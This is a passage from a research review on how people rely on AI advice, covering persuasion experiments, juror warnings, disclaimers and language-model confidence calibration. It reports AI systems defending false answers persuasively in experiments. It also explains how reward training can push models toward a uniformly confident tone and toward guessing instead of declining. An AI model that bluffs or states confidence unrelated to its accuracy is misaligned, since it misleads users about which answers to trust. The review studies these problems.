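| 3: bare AI hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare AI hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment had 123 students and the second had 128. Both ended with a question on which the participant had little confidence. With feedback, a good record made the AI more persuasive, but 61% of participants still accepted the answer of an AI they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance. Without feedback, the AI's record did not affect how persuasive it was.

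Even without feedback, the students said that the AI with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, but they did not act on this when deciding whether to follow it. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between what people say about an adviser and how much they follow it.

These two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made participants harder to persuade, because the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

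Learning from feedback did not make people more discerning here. The AI's last answer was always false, so the 67% had come to trust the AI enough to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned from feedback how reliable the AI had been overall, but they could not tell from this that its next answer was wrong.

### What conversation adds

Some participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation with the AI. The hint read "The correct answer is", followed by the AI's choice, with no reasons. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of people if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. On the researchers' main measure, a good record increased persuasion by a similar amount for hints and conversations, so people may learn to trust a chatbot much as they learn to trust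 any other signal. Conversations persuaded more people overall, at 42% against 17% for hints.

Having an argument to examine also apparently helped people spot mistakes. On the first four questions, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 81% of conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, although the right and wrong answers came from different AIs talking to different people. With hints, participants accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, which shows no discernment.

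Resisting a false answer from the AI did not make people warier of it on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Users who catch a chatbot's errors may therefore treat each one as an isolated disagreement and not learn how reliable the chatbot is.

Even this discernment depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when participants were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when they were 50% confident. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better protected.

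### Why people learned nothing without feedback

Fixing agreement at half removed the clue that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had used. The clue would probably have been of little use anyway, because people were right on only about 49% of the 30 questions, and at that level the formula gives every adviser the same agreement rate. Weighting agreement by confidence would not have helped, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

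The questions also offered fewer clues than numerical ones do. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the years of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Each adviser gave a year and a range. A range of several centuries suggests that the adviser knows little, and a date of 1450 for the United States constitution is obviously wrong. A good estimate may also help the listener remember the date. A choice between two options provides much less information about the adviser, and a chatbot can defend an implausible choice with a fluent explanation.

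Four questions is also a very small sample. By the calculation above, even someone who always knew the right answer would need about 18 questions to tell an 80% accurate adviser from a coin toss. The AIs in these experiments were always right or always wrong, which made them easier to tell apart, but only for people who could recognise a right answer.

The AI may have been more persuasive than a chatbot would be in ordinary use, because it was trying to win the argument and participants earned nothing for being accurate. But GPT-4.5 sometimes undermined itself by abandoning its side, almost always when it had to defend a false answer. This happened in 3% of all conversations in the first two experiments and 8% in the third, and never with GPT-5. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake might be more convincing than one defending an answer it would not have chosen. The experiments also cannot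 show what people would learn from hundreds of conversations over several months, or from the partial and unreliable feedback of everyday life.

### Comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. The researchers assigned the human advisers a side in the same way. They did not tell people whether their adviser was a person or an AI, though 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

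Across all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The AI already had a large lead on the first question, before either had a record. When that conversation began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the humans persuaded 50%. A perfect record then helped the AI much more than it helped the humans, as the table shows.

The human advisers in this comparison were strangers who often knew little about the subject, and an expert might have done better. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An adviser who supports the right answer with false claims may not gain much credit for being right.

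The humans were less persuasive than the AI, which may have made their mistakes easier to spot. On the last question, the humans won 65% of arguments when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a d′ of about 0.8. The AI won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.4. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, but it fits earlier research by Khan and colleagues (2024), cited by Jones and colleagues, in which being right helped stronger debaters less than weaker ones.

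Jones and colleagues conclude from these results that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is well supported, but the second claim is less certain. In the third experiment, the AI that was always right persuaded 67% of people who could see its record and only 38% of those who could not, so feedback seems to have raised trust as well as lowered it.

### Which everyday advice brings feedback?

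People find out within minutes whether some everyday advice worked, such as directions to a station or a fix for a software error. They can learn from these results if success is easy to recognise, but a spreadsheet formula may produce a plausible number and still be wrong.

Much of the advice that people most need is hard to check. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary and career advice may come too late to learn from. A failed job application or business decision has many possible causes besides bad advice, and disputes about history, politics or relationships may never be settled. Sometimes following the advice prevents people from checking it. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that turns down an applicant and so never finds out how that student would have done.

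The same chatbot can give both kinds of advice. Someone who has seen it fix a dozen software errors has good evidence about its programming but very little about its advice on pensions. Yet people who come to trust an adviser on one task tend to trust it on others too, as the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions showed.

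## Do warnings and training make people more discerning or only more doubtful?

When people get no feedback, the obvious remedy is to warn or teach them in advance, but a warning can make their decisions worse even if it reduces over-reliance. Suppose an adviser answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. A person follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the person scores 63 from following right answers and 6 from rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 69. If a warning lowers both rates by 15 percentage points, the total falls to 52.5 + 10.5 = 63.

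| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 69 |
| After the warning | 52.5 of 70 | 19.5 of 30 | 63 |
| With better discernment instead | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78 |

The gap between the two rates is still 10 points, and d′ falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.29. The score drops because most of the adviser's answers are right, so most of the extra rejections are of right answers. Someone who followed every answer would score 70, and scoring higher requires discernment.

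General doubt does more harm as advisers become more accurate. If the adviser were right 95 times out of 100, the same warning would lower the score by 13.5. It would raise the score only if the adviser were wrong more than half the time. A warning can still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. In the earlier example, it would have to do more than 2.3 times as much harm. Doubt is also less useful when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

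### Warning jurors about eyewitnesses

American judges have warned jurors about eyewitnesses since the 1970s, and psychologists have tested whether the warnings help. A typical experiment varies the judge's instruction and the quality of the identification. If the instruction improves discernment, it should widen the gap in guilty verdicts between strong and weak identifications.

The most common warning, the *Telfaire* instruction, reminds jurors to consider factors such as whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. In 2012, New Jersey introduced a much more detailed warning, often called the Henderson instruction. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording, that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate reliability, and that an officer who knows which person is the suspect may influence the witness. It also lists features of a proper line-up, such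 as a minimum of six people or photographs.

*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction on 335 people recruited online. Each watched a video of at least half an hour showing a robbery and murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong eyewitness evidence, the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was, showed eight photographs and told the witness that the offender might not be among them. In the version with weak evidence, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed five photographs, gave no such caution and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a short one based on Florida's.

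The table shows their results alongside those of two earlier experiments they describe, one by Greene on the *Telfaire* instruction and one by Pawlenko and colleagues on a slide presentation.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Guilty verdicts, strong identification | Guilty verdicts, weak identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No *Telfaire* instruction | 41% | 3% |
| Greene | *Telfaire* instruction | 7% | 3% |
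| Papailiou and colleagues | Short standard instruction | 26% | 23% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides on eyewitness reliability | 55% | 16% |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions but left the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak identifications at three points. Jurors became more doubtful but no more discerning, although they rated their understanding of the instruction at least 5.5 out of 6 on average. In Greene's study, jurors distinguished well between strong and weak identifications without the *Telfaire* instruction, but hardly at all with it. In later tests, that instruction either made jurors more sceptical in general or had no effect.

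*Henderson Instructions*, a second test of the New Jersey instruction, reached a similar conclusion with 468 adults. The instruction made them more sceptical of the identification regardless of its quality, but this scepticism did not carry over to their verdicts.

Whether this counts as failure depends on how harmful wrongful convictions are compared with wrongful acquittals. Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer in one of the cases that led to the New Jersey instruction, welcomed the finding in an interview with the public radio station WCLK (2016), on the principle that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting guilty people go free. Anyone who accepts that principle can favour a warning that has no effect on discernment, even though it also leads jurors to discount witnesses whom the police have questioned properly. Yokum, one of the researchers, called the question open.

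### Instructions that did better

Pawlenko and colleagues' slides had the effect that the New Jersey instruction was meant to have. They showed some of their 293 student participants 24 slides on the factors that make an identification reliable. Compared with students who received standard instructions, those who saw the slides gave more guilty verdicts for strong identifications and fewer for weak ones. The students read a short case description instead of watching a trial, which may have made the relevant facts easier to notice. Papailiou and colleagues also doubt that courts would readily adopt a slide show, because it is unclear whether the judge or an expert witness would present it.

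Judges may be able to achieve something similar with a few sentences. Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, tested instructions that briefly explain why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court and consider the witness's confidence at the line-up. In the first study, with 1,614 people, the instructions reduced guilty votes, which could again have reflected general doubt. In the second, with 2,911 people, jurors distinguished better between witnesses with low and high initial confidence when the judge gave reasons and also told them directly what they "should consider". Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it simple*, likewise concluded that concise instructions could help jurors discount confidence expressed in court.

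These instructions tell jurors to rely on a witness's confidence at the line-up instead of confidence at trial, which is a poorer clue to accuracy. Warning jurors that confidence can mislead, without telling them what to use instead, seems to achieve less. *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt* (Pennekamp and Rubínová, 2025) found that warnings about the link between confidence and accuracy did not change mock jurors' opinions.

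*Evaluating witness testimony* argues that judges should treat such directions as training. It recommends that judges explain the research behind a warning and give examples of memory failure, and that they do this before jurors hear the evidence. Jurors build a story from the evidence as they hear it, so a later warning may change little. Jurors may also apply a warning selectively, for instance by deciding that confident witnesses can be wrong in general but not in this case.

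Even specific information can fail if it doesn't help with the decision. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) showed 487 people videos of real witnesses to a staged laptop theft. Each person judged two correct and two false identifications, without knowing how many were false. One group received a traditional warning, another was told that witnesses with low, moderate and high confidence are right about 65%, 75% and 95% of the time, and a third received no instruction.

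Overall, people accepted 78% of the true identifications and rejected 63% of the false ones. Neither instruction reliably improved these figures or changed how people used the witnesses' confidence. Their confidence would have been a useful clue, because witnesses who were right stated an average confidence of about 80%, compared with about 55% for those who were wrong. Helm and Chen suggest that the instructions were too brief and that people relied on many other clues.

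The benchmarks may also have been part of the problem. They put the accuracy of even unsure witnesses well above 50%, so someone who applied them literally would have believed every witness, although half the identifications in the experiment were false. For a yes-or-no decision, people need to know the level of confidence below which they should not believe a witness.

Helm and Chen's analysis of the participants' reasons suggests what a better lesson might contain. People who judged well often mentioned what witnesses said about their own confidence, their attention and the difficulty of the choice. Those who judged poorly put more weight on detailed descriptions and signs of hesitation. This fits the earlier finding that detail can make a wrong answer seem well informed, but the link between people's reasons and how well they judged is only a correlation. Helm and Chen also point out that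 earlier researchers had tested all the successful instructions on scripted cases, in which the experimenters chose how good and bad identifications differed. Real identifications may be harder to tell apart, even after training.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

AI companies often attach a standing reminder to check the answers, much like a judge's general warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a reminder with two other changes to AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas and jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

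One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. For a third, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the argument without the conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer to a logic question when it differed from their own. The d′ values are calculated from these percentages.

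| Advice on logic questions | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to follow fewer right answers. With the disclaimer, people seemed to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with ordinary advice. Only the disclaimer reliably improved Bo and colleagues' overall measure, the rate of following right answers divided by the rate of following wrong ones.

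That ratio can mislead, because it may rise when people merely become more doubtful. In the example at the start of this section, it rises from 1.13 to 1.15 as the score falls. The disclaimer's effect on the logic questions looks larger, since the gap between the two rates grew from 10 points to 27. But the result is fragile. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of three interventions, once on the logic task and under three definitions of reliance on the jar task. Only one of the 12 comparisons with ordinary advice showed a reliable improvement, and only narrowly (p = .04).

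The disclaimer was also identical on every answer, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. If it improved discernment, it probably did so by prompting people to examine the argument, which is possible with logic questions. But people spent little more time on the advice with the disclaimer than without it, which counts against that explanation.

The disclaimer seemed to act as a general warning on the jar task, where people had much less to check. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people given ordinary advice followed 80% of the estimates that would have improved their answer and 61% of those that would not. With the disclaimer, the figures were 74% and 53%. Neither drop was reliable, and d′ stayed at about 0.57.

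None of the three changes reliably improved final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They also became more confident after choosing wrongly than after choosing correctly, so their confidence was of little use for spotting mistakes.

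Bo and colleagues expect that a constant disclaimer may lose its effect as people learn to ignore it. Their participants saw it on only four questions, in a session of about ten minutes, so the experiment could not show how soon this might happen.

A more recent experiment suggests that an argument people can check helps more than a call for caution. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When the AI also explained its answer, people accepted 89% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

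With only 20 people per group, these figures are imprecise. The explanations also did not help with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. People who read an explanation from an AI corrected 16% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. No form of support improved accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer. Flaws may be easier to spot in a verbal argument about a verbal question than in a description of a picture.

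### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions in 2021 and found that these reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and explanation. However, people disliked the versions that worked best. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this research for the finding that people with a low "need for cognition", who do not enjoy effortful thinking, are more likely to over-rely.

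Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment, including those who saw ordinary advice, answered before seeing the advice. The results therefore show what a disclaimer adds when people have already thought about the question. People who turn straight to a chatbot may respond differently to a disclaimer.

People can also find good advice harder to accept when they already have an answer. In a separate study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, still far below what they could have expected from copying it. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it conflicted with theirs.

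When 80 other people saw an AI's answer from the start, the four groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the AI's own 60%. The puzzles and the AI's accuracy differed between the two studies, so answering first may not have caused the difference. Still, the difference fits egocentric discounting, people's habit of giving advice too little weight.

### Examples of errors and lessons in AI literacy

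Showing people examples of an AI system's errors could make them more discerning if the errors follow a pattern they can recognise. Suppose a system answers 100 two-option questions, getting 54 of 60 right on vocabulary and 16 of 40 right on arithmetic. Someone who follows every answer scores 70. Someone who has learned from examples to follow the system on vocabulary and choose the other option on arithmetic scores 54 + 24 = 78.

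This works even if the system sounds equally sure every time, because people can judge by the type of question. Examples that show no pattern would amount to a vivid warning, as would striking failures that made people overestimate how often the system is wrong. Even good examples can become misleading when the company updates the system.

The same distinction applies to lessons in AI literacy, which teach how such systems work and where they fail. Telling people that chatbots can invent information gives them a reason to doubt every answer equally, whereas teaching them how to check a citation, or which kinds of question a system tends to get wrong, helps them decide which answers to doubt. The trials by Bo and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues included neither kind of lesson. The closest parallel among the experiments described here is the set of slides for jurors, which taught people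 to look for specific features of an identification.

Frequent use of AI does not seem to replace such lessons. Bo and colleagues found that frequent users rated the AI's advice more favourably but did not differ from others in how they relied on it. Describing an adviser accurately is not enough either, since Zonca and colleagues' participants still misused advice after learning each adviser's accuracy and average confidence.

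### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

People may also reject good advice because they overestimate their own judgment. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to correct this overconfidence. Participants used five facts about a person to predict whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they often didn't.

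In the first experiment, with 114 students, telling people the correct answers during practice did not reduce their overconfidence. In the second, with 148 people, showing them a chart comparing their average confidence with their accuracy did not reduce it either. Sieck and Arkes suspected that people had dismissed the chart, perhaps by deciding that the practice questions had been unusually hard.

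In the third experiment, the researchers made the chart harder to ignore. After 60 practice judgments, 38 of the 75 students had to recall their accuracy and average confidence and work out how far to adjust their confidence. In the next stage, these students looked at the equation's prediction 68% of the time, compared with 48% for the other students. Their final answers matched the prediction in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the others, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 64%.

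That improvement does not require discernment. If people departed at random from an equation that was 77% accurate, those who matched it 78% of the time would be right in about 65% of cases, and those who matched it 87% of the time would be right in about 70%. The actual figures were slightly lower. The students had become more willing to follow an adviser more accurate than they were, which is the opposite of what a general warning does. There is no sign that they had learned when to overrule the equation.

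*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) applied the idea to AI advice on whether a person's income was above a certain level. It first compared three ways of correcting self-confidence, in a test with 241 people and no AI. One group had to consider why their answers might be wrong, a second bet on their answers, and a third made 20 practice predictions and then saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. All three groups made more accurate predictions than a control group that received no correction. Confidence also matched accuracy better in the first and third groups, but not reliably in the betting group. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the first and third groups did theirs.

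In a further experiment, 117 people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. They all answered before seeing the advice, and about half had received the practice and feedback beforehand. That half rejected correct advice less often than the others, and their final answers were more accurate than both the others' and the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they also more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's.

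The evidence for better discernment is weaker. There was no consistent change in over-reliance or in accuracy on the questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People who received feedback were already more accurate before they saw any advice, which could explain part of their higher final score. Comparing one's own confidence with the AI's is useful only if both tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. An AI that always reported 95% confidence would nearly always appear more confident than the person, even when it was wrong.

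### Effects and costs compared

The table compares each intervention with its control group. An asterisk marks a change that could have been due to chance. "Not separated" means the experiment measured how often people followed the advice but did not report right and wrong advice separately.

| Intervention | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% to 44%* | 34% to 29%* | No reliable change | Little extra time |
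| Disclaimer, jars (Bo and colleagues) | 61% to 53%* | 20% to 26%* | No reliable change | Little extra time |
| Highlighted words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% to 38% | 34% to 48%* | No reliable change | More time, lower ratings |
| Answer left out, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% to 37% | 34% to 42%* | No reliable change | More time |
| Feedback on own confidence (*Are You Really Sure?*) | No reliable change | Fell | Rose | 20 practice predictions |
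| Stronger feedback on own confidence (Sieck and Arkes) | Not separated | Not separated | 64% to 68% | Questions about own results |

Extra effort did not reliably lead to better decisions. On the jar task, people who had to finish the AI's calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as those who saw the result. Many apparently decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Their ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart, measured by d′, showed almost no change.

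People in *Are You Really Sure?* also found thinking of reasons against their own answers more complex and mentally tiring than the other methods, so it may suit a medical diagnosis better than a quick everyday question. Practice with feedback was less unpleasant, but it takes time and requires questions with known answers. A hospital could take these from old cases, but someone who asks a chatbot for career advice has nothing comparable to practise on.

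## Do AI systems' words signal their accuracy, and do people use the signal?

The wording of an AI system's ordinary answers is usually a poor guide to which ones are right, although asking the system for a percentage confidence can give a better one. People do respond to wording, and rely less on an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but". Such hedges help people judge which answers to rely on if they appear mostly in wrong answers, or if they prompt people to check for themselves. Otherwise they mainly make people trust the system's answers less overall.

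### Probabilities, percentages and ordinary wording

Researchers can often measure a language model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Most users do neither, so they can judge its confidence only from the wording of the answer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared these signals on a puzzle. A person who could see a target pattern told an AI system which of 24 pieces to place. The system could see the pieces but not the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

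| Source of GPT-4.1's confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Internal probability, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Percentages given on request | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Rescaling removed most of the overconfidence but did not improve resolution, which was weak throughout. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, mistakes rose from 19% to 50% of placements, but the model's reported uncertainty barely changed. The model tended to report almost as much confidence when it chose a lookalike as when it chose the right piece.

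The model's partner received little of even this weak signal. GPT-4.1 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, hedged in fewer than 1% of turns. When working from images, they asked for clarification in 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. People who read GPT-4.1's ordinary messages rated its apparent confidence at 86 out of 100 and could not tell right placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). But the wording was not hiding a good signal here, because these readers saw a harder set of turns, on which the model's own percentages also had an AUC of 0.5.

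*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites two other studies that found the same tendency not to hedge. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In Harsha and colleagues (2023), models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

### How accurate are the percentages?

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence as a percentage on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic questions from the American law school admission test, and when judging whether someone else's answer was fabricated. On easy science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

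Psychologists have long known this "hard–easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, because confidence then changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. An average such as 88% against 79% therefore depends on the mix of questions, and the same models would have looked worse on a harder set.

To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also gave the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81% when it was 92%.

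The models differed greatly in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of 80% when its true chance of being right was 53%. Its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 53% when its true chance was 54%, and it adjusted almost fully to difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other six.

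The result is encouraging for percentages, but the task made difficulty unusually easy to see. A one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. Noticing that a remembered date or drug dose is wrong takes a different kind of self-knowledge. Newer models have also replaced all 11, so the figures describe a recent generation, not the systems people now use.

### Why training can make models too sure

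Models first learn from large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which is called post-training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had publicly available weights.

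Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Presenting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The combined increase varied widely between models. The larger Llama model's error rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while the smaller Gemma model's rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

The chat format may matter because the models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the model's turn of the conversation, the model's confidence in it was 16 to 27 points higher on average than when the same answer came from the user, depending on how they asked for confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

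Much of post-training relies on rewards. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the model being trained learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

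A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right. Sounding sure earns a bonus b, but sounding sure and being wrong costs a penalty L. The model gains by sounding sure whenever

b > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > 1 − b/L

Suppose a model gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever it sounds sure and a penalty of 0.5 when a confident answer is wrong. Sounding sure then raises its expected reward only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right, so its tone carries information about accuracy. If the people comparing answers cannot spot confident mistakes, the penalty is zero and sounding sure always raises the reward, which favors the same confident tone for every answer.

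Another possible cause affects the internal probabilities directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who argue that training on preferences leads a model to neglect alternative answers that might be correct and concentrate probability on one answer. Post-training worsened calibration in the experiment with six models, but the experiment did not test which of these mechanisms was responsible.

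### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, but training may discourage this. According to Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models learn to predict an answer, even a wrong one, instead of recognising that they lack the answer.

The more often a model guesses when it does not know, the less a user can trust its answers. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and one guesses on 60% of the other 30, it gives 18 wrong answers, so 80% of its answers are right. If the other guesses on only 10%, it gives three wrong answers, so 96% of its answers are right. A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

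A guessing rate also does not measure how sure a model sounds, because the model may say that it is guessing or state the same guess as fact. The rate does not show whether the model's wording separates its correct answers from its wrong guesses either.

### How people react to different phrases

People notice confident and doubtful wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's".

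Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied both the phrases models produce and how people react to them. They asked three models to answer multiple-choice questions and include a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty with each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I'm 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. It was slightly less accurate when it used weaker wording. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever wording they used, so their phrases were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

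In the second part, 45 bilingual participants for each of three languages saw a difficult geography question and only the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

Hedges were less effective in Japanese than in English. Models hedged more often in Japanese, but people also relied more on the hedged answers. This reliance is reasonable because Japanese speakers often add "I think" out of habit. A developer who translates an English hedge therefore cannot assume that it will have the same effect.

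Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on answers with no expression of certainty even more than on strongly worded ones, so a model can seem confident without saying "definitely". Neither this study nor that of Zhou and colleagues could show whether hedges improve discernment, because both measured general trust in different phrases. Testing discernment requires comparing how people use right answers with how they use wrong ones.

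### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the system is now of historical interest. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The AI answered four of the questions correctly. For two groups, the researchers randomly chose half of the AI's answers to begin with a hedge. A fourth group saw no AI answers, which gave a baseline for how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

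| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Half began "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 90% | 52% | 1.24 |
| Half began "It's not clear, but" or similar | 89% | 60% | 0.96 |
| No AI answers | 78% | 35% | 1.15 |

People who saw first-person hedges followed fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. By these figures, first-person hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just lower their trust in general. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

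This is surprising, because random hedges cannot show which answers are wrong. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group helps to explain it. People followed about 93% of unhedged right answers and 89% of hedged ones. For wrong answers, the figures were 56% and 48%. The d′ was about 1.3 with or without a hedge, so a hedge lowered trust in the answer it was attached to without helping people judge whether that answer was right.

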